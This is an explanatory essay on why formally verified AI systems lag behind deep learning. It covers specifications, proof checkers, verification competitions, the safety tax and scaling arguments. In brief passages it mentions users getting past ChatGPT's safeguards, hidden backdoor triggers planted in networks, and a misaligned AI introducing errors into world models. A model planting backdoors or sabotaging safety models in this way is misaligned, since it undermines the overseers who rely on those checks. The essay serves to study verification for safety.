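# The performance gap between provably safe AI architectures and deep learning

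## What a safety proof about an AI system says

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, has produced the most capable AI systems in use, but nobody can prove much about what those systems will do. Other systems come with a mathematical proof that their behaviour stays within stated limits. Computer scientists have built compilers and the core of an operating system with such proofs, and some researchers want the same for AI. So far, the AI systems that carry proofs are smaller, narrower or more expensive than the best networks. The performance gap is what a developer gives up in accuracy, cost, scale or range of tasks by choosing one of them.

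### Learned behaviour and the limits of testing

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. With this rule and two inputs, the unit computes $y = \max(0,\, w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$, where $b$ is one more adjustable number. Layers of these units feed into more layers, and the largest networks have many billions of weights.

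A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets those weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the data and repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that Dawn Song, Yoshua Bengio and six other researchers first drafted for a conference in Singapore, defines an AI model as a program "often automatically created by learning from data". Anyone who wants to know what a network will do mostly has to run it, because its weights contain no readable instructions like the line in an ordinary program that rejects a wrong password.

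An AI system cannot be tested on every possible input. Even a small grey image, 28 pixels on each side with 256 shades per pixel, can take $256^{784}$ forms, a number with 1,889 digits. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the system may behave unexpectedly on the rest. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper, notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. The paper adds that a saboteur can plant a hidden trigger in a network, and that finding the trigger without already knowing it is cryptographically hard.

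Tests can still support a statistical claim. If an autonomous car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues reason, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (The usual 95 per cent bound is looser, at about three per million.) This inference holds only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers might, for instance, become more aggressive around cars they know are autonomous. The inference fails entirely against attackers, because they do not choose their inputs at random.

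Logic explains why more tests of the same kind never add up to "never". Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, write the safety of a program $P$ as

$$\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s),$$

which means that for every input $x$ and every number of steps $s$, running $P$ on $x$ for $s$ steps produces no violation. Logicians call a claim of this shape $\Pi_1$. Its denial is a $\Sigma_1$ claim, and a single bad input settles it. A passed test settles one case of the "for every" and leaves the others open. Cleverer searching does not help: under mild assumptions about what counts as a violation, Kang and Kim prove that any computable search which gives up after a limited number of tries will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. Real computers have finite memory, so a defender could in principle check every state, but $n$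 bits of memory allow up to $2^n$ states and a real machine has billions of bits.

It may still be possible to prove a particular program safe. The theorem rules out only a single procedure that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe.

### What a proof needs

A safety proof needs a system, a specification that precisely states the property to be proved, assumptions about the conditions in which the system runs, and a verifier, which is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification. The short program below illustrates this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It is a variant of one in the Dafny tutorial and returns the absolute value of a whole number.

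```
method Abs(n: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures 0 <= r
{
  r := n;
  if r < 0 {
    r := -r;
  }
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the specification, which requires that the result is never negative. If `n` is below zero, the program flips its sign, so the result is positive. If `n` is zero or more, the program leaves it unchanged. These two cases cover every integer, so this short argument proves the specification for infinitely many inputs.

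Longer programs, with loops or no fixed end, usually need an invariant, a property that holds in every starting state, remains true after each step and rules out a violation. Each condition concerns one state or one step, as Kang and Kim point out, so a person or a tool can prove it from the code without following any run. Induction on the number of steps then extends the result to all runs.

The eight lines rely on the unstated assumption that integers have no upper or lower limit, which is true in Dafny but not in many other languages. Java's ordinary integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest of them has no positive counterpart, and Java's standard absolute-value function returns a negative number for it. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a proposal to add a safer function to the language, calls this "surprising, but true". The Dafny proof remains valid for unlimited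 integers, but a programmer who relied on it for a Java version would be wrong about how that program behaves.

Dafny lets programmers write down the assumptions they can foresee. Its tutorial has a program that returns $x+y$ and $x-y$, with a specification that the first must be larger than $x$ and the second smaller. The verifier rejects the program until the programmer adds the requirement that $y$ be positive.

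A program can also meet a specification that is nearly useless. If the only requirement is that the result is never negative, a program that ignores its input and always returns 0 meets it. To exclude that program, the programmer has to add that the result equals `n` or `-n`. According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), verification tools establish that a program meets its specification but give little help in judging whether the specification captures what people meant, and even experts overlook subtle errors in specifications. Engineers treat these as separate jobs, which *The Singapore Consensus* describes as verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?").

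The verifier must also be sound, meaning that everything it declares proved is true under the stated assumptions. Soundness can fail in practice. On 25 July 2026 someone published a claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, in Lean, a language whose small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects proofs. According to the timeline on Openwall (2026), a computer-security site, a user traced the result to a kernel bug three days later, and Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, submitted a fix the same day. Lean's official note explains that the kernel had bypassed the type checker when handling one unusual kind of data type. An independent checker did not share this bug but had a different one, and a malicious proof could exploit both at once. Lean's September release notes (2026) list three more soundness bugs, found by adversarial testing with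 AI. Such bugs matter most when the supplier of a proof has a reason to get a false one accepted.

The mathematical theory behind the proof must also be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kang and Kim show that if a consistent theory proves a "never" statement, the statement is true. If it were false, some finite run would violate it, and the theory could prove that this run does so, contradicting itself. No theory of the relevant strength can prove its own consistency, but this is a small worry compared with the others, since every proof in the theory relies on the same assumption and mathematicians have examined it for a century.

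A sound verifier may fail to prove things that are true. Many verifiers work with an over-approximation, a description that includes every behaviour that can occur and perhaps some that cannot. Suppose a tool has to bound $x - x$, given only that $x$ lies between 0 and 1. If it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated, it gets the range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. If everything in the over-approximation is safe, so is the real system. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the developer must either do the extra work of using a finer description or change the system.

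### The same sentence about a chatbot

The requirement "the program never returns a negative number" can be written as `0 <= r`, but "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" has no such translation. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many other facts about the world, so Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a robust formal version would need a very detailed model of the world. They consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. A verifier would then need a reliable way to read a network's beliefs, which is difficult when the network's workings are opaque. Harm also has borderline cases, and people disagree about whether a given person was harmed.

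A developer could settle for a proxy, such as requiring that no answer contain a phrase from a list of dangerous instructions. This rule is easy to state and enforce, but a system under pressure to be useful can avoid the listed phrases and give the same instructions in other words. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

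Safety is easier to specify for machines that move through space. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, contrasts control systems, where safety can mean that a small drone does not hit the ceiling, with chatbots, where its meaning depends on the context. A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For example, an engineer can define a collision even though nobody has a formal definition of "looks like a pedestrian". Some narrow digital and biological properties can also be specified. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

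### Four meanings of "provably safe"

Because properties differ so much in how easily people can state them, the phrase "provably safe" has come to cover four sorts of claim.

- Some proofs concern a network's outputs. For every input in a stated set, the output meets a stated condition: $f(x) \in Y$ for all $x \in X$. A typical result is that an image classifier keeps its answer when an attacker changes each pixel by no more than a small amount.
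- Others concern a conventional program, often one that surrounds an AI system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes proofs that an agent can operate only within approved systems and that access controls strictly govern which resources a process can read or write.
- A proof may concern outcomes in a modelled world. The verifier takes a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and shows that no harmful outcome follows, or bounds its probability. The three-part design known as guaranteed safe AI is built around claims of this sort.
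- Finally, there are probabilistic arguments about training or inference. A theorem may state that a procedure converges towards meeting the specification as data or computation grows. A theory of how networks generalise might likewise let developers extrapolate from tests to untested inputs.

Readers can easily mistake a proof of one safety property for a proof of another. A proof that a vision system is robust to small numerical changes in pixels does not show that a car using the system will not hit people. *Science of Safe AI* lists rain, fog and physical alterations to the scene among practical disturbances, and the proof does not cover these. Similarly, a verified sandbox, the software enclosure in which an agent runs, may keep the agent away from forbidden files but do nothing about bad advice that reaches the user through a permitted channel.

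A proof about modelled outcomes can be mistaken for a proof about real ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple lower bound on real-world safety. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy proved safe in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For an error probability of one in a thousand at each of a thousand steps, that guarantees only about a 37 per cent chance of staying safe, even if the proof is flawless. Convergence theorems can also be misread, because they describe where a procedure ends up with unlimited resources, while developers release systems whose training stopped before that point. Unless the theorem includes a rate of convergence, it doesn't limit how far the released system can be from the result it describes.

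### How strong a guarantee is

Guarantees differ in strength as well as in subject. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, which allows comparison between systems |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly varied contents |
| 4 | An automated search for failures that adapts to the system's responses |
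| 5 | A similar search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | Probabilistic sampling that would reach every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | The same eventual coverage, with the likeliest trouble spots first |
| 8 | Coverage with a known figure for what remains unexamined after a finite run |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
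| 10 | A level 9 guarantee with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They count levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong. They consider level 9 sufficient for a formal proof because people don't need to understand the proof if they can trust the program that checks it, and that program can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. The Lean faults of 2026 show how much this approach depends on the checker.

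Level 8 is the most debatable of the three. At this level, a developer knows how much of the system's state space nobody has examined, but an attacker needs only one failure in the unexamined part. Under Kang and Kim's stricter standard, only a derivation assures a statement, so knowing the size of the unexamined part does not establish that a failure can never occur.

The scale also measures only the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues use separate scales for world models, from 0 to 5, and specifications, from 0 to 7. If the specification is trivial, a level 9 proof is as easy to obtain as the program that always returns 0.

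The upper levels were out of reach for the most capable systems when the Singapore conference met in 2025. *The Singapore Consensus* describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions" but adds that existing methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The reasons verifiable systems lag so far behind, and whether better methods can close the gap, affect whether developers should build powerful models only in ways that yield a proof, or keep using deep learning and work on a theory that explains it.

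## How to measure the gap, and why it exists

To measure how much performance is lost by requiring a proof, an evaluator needs two systems that differ only in whether they have one. Both should do the same task, learn from the same data, and use the same amount of compute for training and running. The evaluator must also state which property was proved, because a developer can close almost any gap by proving something trivial.

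Published figures rarely meet these conditions. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best ordinary classifiers label more than 99 per cent of the test images correctly, but some of them were first trained on hundreds of millions of other images. A certified classifier may have been trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The difference between their scores then reflects the difference in training data as well as any accuracy lost by requiring a proof.

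Contest results need similar care. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which research groups submit verifiers and the organisers run them on the same networks. Two of the networks are vision transformers, which are image classifiers with the same basic design as language models. The researchers who supplied them removed every test image that a simple method could already verify and every image on which they had found a successful attack, then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network. A tool that verifies 80 of those 100 has not certified 80 per cent of the full test set, because the sample excludes both the images that were easiest to verify and the known failures.

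### Five gaps

Researchers most often report the gap in accuracy. One small CIFAR-10 classifier in the contest is right on 83.54 per cent of test images, but its certified accuracy is 66.04 per cent when an attacker may shift each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range. A wider version of the network scores 85.37 and 60.28 per cent. The lower certified accuracy may not mean that the wider network is less robust, because certified accuracy also depends on the verifier's time limit. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33 per cent of the wider network's images and 6.58 per cent of the narrower one's. If every unfinished check had ended in a proof, the wider network would have led by 74.61 to 72.62 per cent.

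That limit was 1,000 seconds per image. Across six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks reached it, so the verifier spent about 832 hours on checks that gave no result. A full account of the compute gap includes training, running and proving, and reports each separately, because a model is trained once but run at every use. The gap can be large even without a proof. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, put it at a factor of 100 to 1,000 for language models with most weights set to zero, which makes them easier for people to interpret.

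Network sizes are hard to compare because the verification questions and inputs also differ. The largest network in the 2026 contest has 138 million parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers), while the vision transformers have 68,000 to 76,000. But some questions about the largest network concern a change to a single pixel, and others a change to the whole image. Another benchmark includes networks of up to 67 million parameters that take only two numbers as input. Tools are also limited to smaller networks when the property is stricter. Many verifiers model exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that check a network's actual code, including rounding, and found that networks of 64 to 512 units were at the upper limit of what they could handle.

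A fourth gap is in the share of useful tasks that a verifiable system can do at all. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI, considers such guarantees well suited to electrical grids and supply chains but poorly suited to chatbots. To measure this gap, an evaluator could list the tasks that customers pay for and count those for which somebody has both stated a worthwhile property and proved it. The result depends on how the tasks are weighted, because a proof about a power grid may be very valuable and still cover none of the work that people give to a language model.

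Human labour per guarantee varies just as widely. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits, small parts of a network that do jobs such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. But once a contest team has a working verifier and a template for its property, the next image needs almost no human work. It helps to separate labour that a team does once, such as building the verifier, from labour that recurs with every new version of the model, because a proof that takes six months to redo is of little use for a product that changes every month.

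### The safety tax

For developers, these gaps are part of the alignment tax, or safety tax. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an entry on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, defines it as the extra developer time, extra compute or lost performance that comes with building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. If making a system safe removes all of its performance, developers can only choose between an unsafe system and none. For the cases in between, alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between finding developers and governments willing to accept the tax and reducing it.

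For one kind of performance the definition is exact. *SAVeR²* (2026), which concerns language models that reason step by step, compares the reasoning score $J_r$ of a model with parameters $\theta_0$ before safety training and $\theta$ afterwards:

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0).$$

If $\Delta_r$ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop. A model that falls from 80 to 76 points has a tax of four points, and a model whose score stays the same has a tax of zero. This formula leaves out money and time, and the safety training it describes doesn't produce a proof. For a verifiable system, the tax also has to include the work of producing the proof.

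Researchers disagree about whether such a tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, and cites an experiment with two safety datasets in which the one that improved safety more also reduced general ability more. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) objects that the studies behind this view measured different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming a loss. This approach is better for judging new methods, because defining the loss as inevitable rules out in advance any method that improves safety without one.

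The size of the tax matters because developers compete. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) predicts that they will adopt a safety technique more readily when it is simple to add and does little damage to general capabilities. A heavy tax makes a company's product weaker or more expensive than that of an untaxed rival, which puts the company at a disadvantage unless customers value the guarantee enough to make up the difference.

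Where unverified products can't be sold, a verifiable system competes only with other approved systems, so the performance of the best unverified network is irrelevant. Collins Aerospace, which supplied one of the contest's benchmarks, points out that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance methods to win approval. Dalrymple and colleagues want a similar burden of proof on the developers of any AI system above some threshold of risk or capability. They also think guaranteed safe AI could plausibly remain competitive with systems that carry no guarantee. It would have to keep up as those systems quickly improve.

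### A fixed gap and a widening gap

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of statistics updated in November, shows how quickly deep learning is advancing. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If a verifiable model needed 100 times the compute of an ordinary one, a developer using that entire centre could do only as much as a rival with 15,000 H100s.

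The following calculation is an illustration, and its exponents are not measurements of any verifiable system. Suppose that an ordinary model's loss, the error that training reduces, falls with compute $C$ as

$$L_{\text{ord}}(C) = a\,C^{-0.05},$$

and that a verifiable model needs 100 times the compute to reach any given loss. At equal compute, its loss is

$$L_{\text{ver}}(C) = a\left(\frac{C}{100}\right)^{-0.05} = 100^{0.05}\,L_{\text{ord}}(C) \approx 1.26\,L_{\text{ord}}(C),$$

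or about 26 per cent higher, however large both models become. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, the verifiable model reaches today's ordinary loss after $\ln 100/\ln 5 \approx 2.9$ years. Epoch AI's interval gives a range of 2.6 to 3.3 years.

This lag holds only if the verifiable model's developer can raise spending as fast as the frontier companies do. A developer with a constant budget would have to wait for cheaper chips. Epoch AI finds that a dollar has bought about 49 per cent more chip performance each year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes about eleven and a half years.

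Now suppose instead that the verifiable model improves more slowly with scale:

$$L_{\text{ver}}(C) = a\,C^{-0.04}.$$

Both models have the same constant $a$, so they perform equally well at one unit of compute. To match an ordinary model that uses $C$ units, the verifiable one needs $C^{1.25}$ units, which is $C^{0.25}$ times as many.

| Ordinary model's compute | Fixed gap: extra compute | Fixed gap: lag | Widening gap: extra compute | Widening gap: lag |
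|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^8$ units | 100 times | 2.9 years | 100 times | 2.9 years |
| $10^{10}$ units | 100 times | 2.9 years | 316 times | 3.6 years |
| $10^{12}$ units | 100 times | 2.9 years | 1,000 times | 4.3 years |

With fivefold growth, the widening lag lengthens by three months every year. But an experimenter who compared the models only at $10^8$ units could not tell the two cases apart, because both show a factor of 100 there. A funder should therefore ask for results at several scales. Loss is also only a proxy for usefulness, so the same curves are worth plotting for success at real tasks and for the resources the proof requires, which this calculation leaves out.

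### Possible causes

Whether the gap widens depends on its cause, and one possible cause is that proofs get harder faster than networks grow. A unit that replaces negative totals with zero follows one rule when its total is positive and another when it is negative. A verifier that cannot determine which rule applies may have to try both, and 30 such units allow more than a billion combinations. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) cites an earlier proof that checking the robustness of such networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

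Networks used in practice may be easier to verify than the worst case. Confirming this cause would require enlarging a network while holding the property, data and training method fixed, and showing that proof time rises faster than the time it takes to run the network. Ladner and colleagues give figures for three pairs of narrower and wider classifiers that come close to such a test. The share of checks that ran out of time more than doubled in the pair described above, rose from 2.36 to 4.01 per cent in another, and stayed at about 1.3 per cent in the third, so width alone does not determine the difficulty.

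Restrictions that make a proof easier may also remove functions that the developer needs. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves an extreme case for a fast method that tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each unit. On a certain one-dimensional dataset with three points, this method cannot prove complete robustness for a network of any shape built from the zero-or-positive units described earlier. A more exact verifier might still succeed, so the limit lies more in the method than in the networks. Stronger evidence that a restriction removes needed functions would be a task on which restricted networks stop improving with size while unrestricted ones, trained on the same data, continue to improve. If the restricted networks merely improve more slowly, the restriction requires more compute but doesn't remove any needed functions.

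In perception and language, people may lack a specification to prove. The contest's language benchmark uses networks of about 4,000 parameters, which is tiny even for the contest. They classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then checks a box of such numbers just large enough to hold a group of reworded sentences. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the model that produces the numbers. Verifiers have time and memory to spare on networks this small, so if useful guarantees are still missing, the obstacle is the specification, and faster tools will not remove it.

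A guarantee can also reduce performance even when everyone agrees on the specification. A verifier that uses an over-approximation must block any action it cannot show to be safe. Suppose a warehouse robot must stay one metre away from people and its distance readings may be wrong by half a metre. The verifier will stop it from passing someone at a measured distance of 1.3 metres, although the reading may be exact and the pass safe. Ammann accepts a similar loss in biology, where a rule against any protein that could help a virus enter human cells would also exclude some useful gene therapies. Engineers could confirm the cause by logging blocked actions, checking how many were harmless, and testing whether better sensors or a finer model reduce the number of harmless actions blocked.

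Finally, the gap may reflect where money, hardware and programmers have gone. Standard verification software is designed for networks that fit in one processor's memory, although developers have long split the training of large models across many processors. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted one of these splitting techniques in about 100 lines of code. Their version cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks and gave exactly the same bounds. The contest's organisers published their evaluation software partly because of the cost of renting cloud machines for all the entries.

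If neglect is the main cause, more investment should let verifiers prove the same properties for steadily larger networks. But if the number of cases doubles with each undecided unit, ten times the hardware would let a verifier handle only about three more units. The memory experiment supports a mix of the two explanations. Splitting up the weights helped, but in exhaustive searches most of the memory held other numbers that the verifier keeps for each unit, which splitting did not reduce.

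### The bitter lesson

Money may have gone to deep learning because it worked better. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and reward, argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computation work better than methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that built-in knowledge helps at first, but later stops helping and even holds back further progress.

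The argument in Sutton's essay extends easily to safety proofs, though the essay does not discuss them. Many verifiable designs contain a hand-written world model, or a structure chosen because people could analyse it. In the calculation above, such structure might lower the constant $a$ and so give a good result on a small budget. But it would also make the exponent smaller, which would widen the gap.

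Ammann replies that the lesson counts against hard-coded rules of thumb and favours any method that improves with more parallel computation. Finding a proof is a form of search, and AI systems can learn to write proofs and to help people write formal models. A verifiable approach could then benefit from growth in compute, as deep learning does.

This reply is strongest for proofs, because a small program can check any number of proofs that the search finds. World models are harder. Ammann wants people to be able to audit them and opposes fully automating the work, since a misaligned AI could introduce errors. Human reading speed then limits the size of a model, while Sutton regards the world's complexity as endless. Ammann's answer is that a model can be reliable without being complete. For example, it may state that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature.

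Searching for a proof also differs from searching for a move because a proof must cover every case, while the methods that Sutton praises succeed by finding good approximations. A chess program that examines twice as many positions usually plays a little better, and it never has to examine them all, but a verifier that has covered half of the cases has no proof. To avoid checking every case, the verifier needs a short argument that covers many of them at once, as an invariant does for a conventional program. Ammann's reply depends on such arguments existing for capable AI systems and on learned search being able to find them. If both are true, developers should be able to find useful proofs for steadily larger systems as they use more computation on the search.

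## Proving properties of a network that is already trained

The most direct way to get a provable system is to train a network in the usual way and then run a verifier on the finished weights. Verification does not change the network, so its accuracy stays the same, and the only extra work is running the verifier. This works for some networks and some properties.

As in the first section, the verifier must show that the output of a network $f$ lies in an acceptable set $Y$ for every input in a set $X$, for example that an image keeps its label when each pixel changes slightly. For two classes, *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) expresses this as the requirement that the score of the first class minus the score of the second never falls below zero. Many tools search for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. If a tool shows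 that none exists, it has proved the property.

### Bounds and splits

The simplest verifiers use interval bounds, the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, which they work out layer by layer from the ranges of the inputs. Take a network with two units that apply the zero-or-positive rule, which engineers call ReLU:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

This network computes the absolute value of $x$, so $y$ is never more than 1. Interval bounds give a valid but looser limit of 2, because each unit's output lies between 0 and 1 and so their sum is bounded between 0 and 2. The sum never reaches 2, because the first unit reaches its maximum only at $x = 1$ and the second only at $x = -1$.

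Linear relaxation avoids this error by recording how each unit depends on $x$. CROWN and DeepPoly are two well-known methods of this kind. If a unit's input $z$ can lie anywhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, a straight line between the two ends of its graph lies on or above the graph:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both units, so the first is at most $(x+1)/2$ and the second at most $(-x+1)/2$. When the verifier adds these bounds, $x$ cancels and the result is $y \le 1$, which is exact.

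The verifier has to choose each lower bound, because any line $\alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 lies on or below the graph. Slopes of 0 for both units give the exact bound $y \ge 0$, but slopes of 1 and 0 give $y \ge x$ and so only $y \ge -1$. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 contest described by Ladner and colleagues, tunes its bounds by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains a network. In a deep network, it combines the lines of all the layers into one linear expression in the inputs, whose largest value over a box of inputs is easy to find.

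Linear bounds are not always tight enough. Consider

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

Its graph is flat at zero until $x = 0$, rises to a peak of ½ at $x = ½$ and falls back to zero at $x = 1$. The best linear bound is

$$h \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}(2x-1) = \frac{3}{4},$$

and no other slope improves on it. A verifier that has to prove $h \le ½$ must do something else.

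Branch and bound divides the problem into cases. In the first example, if $x$ is zero or more, the second unit is always 0 and the first equals $x$, so even interval bounds give $y \le 1$. The case where $x$ is zero or less is the mirror image. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof. In the second example, $h$ is 0 whenever $x$ is negative. When $x$ is not negative, the first unit equals $x$ exactly, and a slope of ½ for the second gives

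$$h \le x - \frac{1}{2}(2x-1) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Two units were undecided, meaning that the verifier could not tell which side of zero their inputs were on, but one split was enough.

α,β-CROWN repeats this procedure on a graphics processor. It computes linear bounds, and if they don't settle the property, it splits on an undecided unit and bounds each part again, using the chosen sign as an extra constraint. It drops each part that it proves safe and splits the rest further, until nothing is left, a counterexample turns up or the time runs out.

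### Why the cases multiply

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so $n$ of them allow up to $2^n$ cases. Units whose sign the bounds already settle add no cases. A large network can therefore be easier to verify over a tiny input set than a small network over a wide one. The difficulty also depends on how the network computes its function. A contest benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites networks so that they give the same outputs but have more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove. Developers can instead train networks to be easy to verify.

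Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The idea is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, has a list of clauses such as "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(q - p - r)$$

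equals 1 when this clause holds and 0 when it does not. The function $h$ above deals with inputs that are neither 0 nor 1: between these two values it is positive, so requiring $h = 0$ for each variable excludes them. A counterexample to the claim "no input satisfies every clause" is then a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT and for thousands of other problems that have resisted one for decades. The contest includes 100 networks built from such puzzles. Half have a solution and half do not, so the organisers know the right answers and can catch faulty tools.

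*Reluplex* was also the name of a verifier, which extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the verifier lets a unit's recorded output temporarily disagree with its input, repairs the disagreements as it goes, and splits a unit only if it has to. Katz and colleagues tried it on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft on how to turn to avoid collisions. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 units, about ten times the size that earlier methods could analyse. One property they checked was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises that the way is clear. Proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The contest still uses these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

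### What verifiers can do now

The main track of the 2026 contest had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 checks. A few of them show the range:

| Task | Parameters | What the tool has to prove | Time per check | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around reworded sentences | 20 seconds | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 116 seconds | 186 |
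| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label when each pixel shifts by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds | 200 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label under small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 200 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Same label when between one and all of the pixels change | 20 minutes on average | 18 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks, or 94 per cent. This does not mean that 94 per cent of the networks behaved as required. In 1,182 cases the tool found a counterexample, so 59 per cent of all checks ended in a proof. The mix also favours small networks, since the sentence classifiers account for almost a third of the checks and the 138-million-parameter network for about one in 190. A deliberately simple entry, which searches for counterexamples and then applies linear relaxation without any splitting, settled 46 per cent.

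*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same tool had won a year earlier by settling 2,575 checks on 16 benchmarks. Comparing the two totals does not measure progress, because the set of checks changed. In both years the tool combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months by directing an AI coding tool. It settled 3,108 checks without a recorded error. If part of the gap comes from a shortage of skilled programmers, as the previous section suggested, AI may reduce that part quickly. But Vibecheck combines familiar techniques, and the number of cases still grows in the same way.

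Transformers are harder to verify than the networks in the examples above. Their attention step multiplies numbers that depend on the input, then uses exponentials to turn scores into weights. A verifier must also enclose these curves between straight lines, and splitting a curve once does not make it straight. The α,β-CROWN team, which supplied the contest's two vision transformers, cut them to two and three layers with three attention heads each and replaced layer normalisation with another standard component. The models label only 60 and 62 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, far below the best ordinary classifiers. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as the larger of the two.

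One benchmark in the contest uses bigger networks, image generators of up to 68 million parameters, some of which contain transformer parts. They draw a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. The tool must prove that a second network, given the picture, estimates a distance close to the requested one. Only five input numbers vary, which keeps the problem manageable. No network in the contest generates text, but the team behind NeuralSAT, another contest tool, has begun work on bounds for large GPT models in a September 2026 preprint that Ladner and colleagues cite.

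### Larger networks and richer properties

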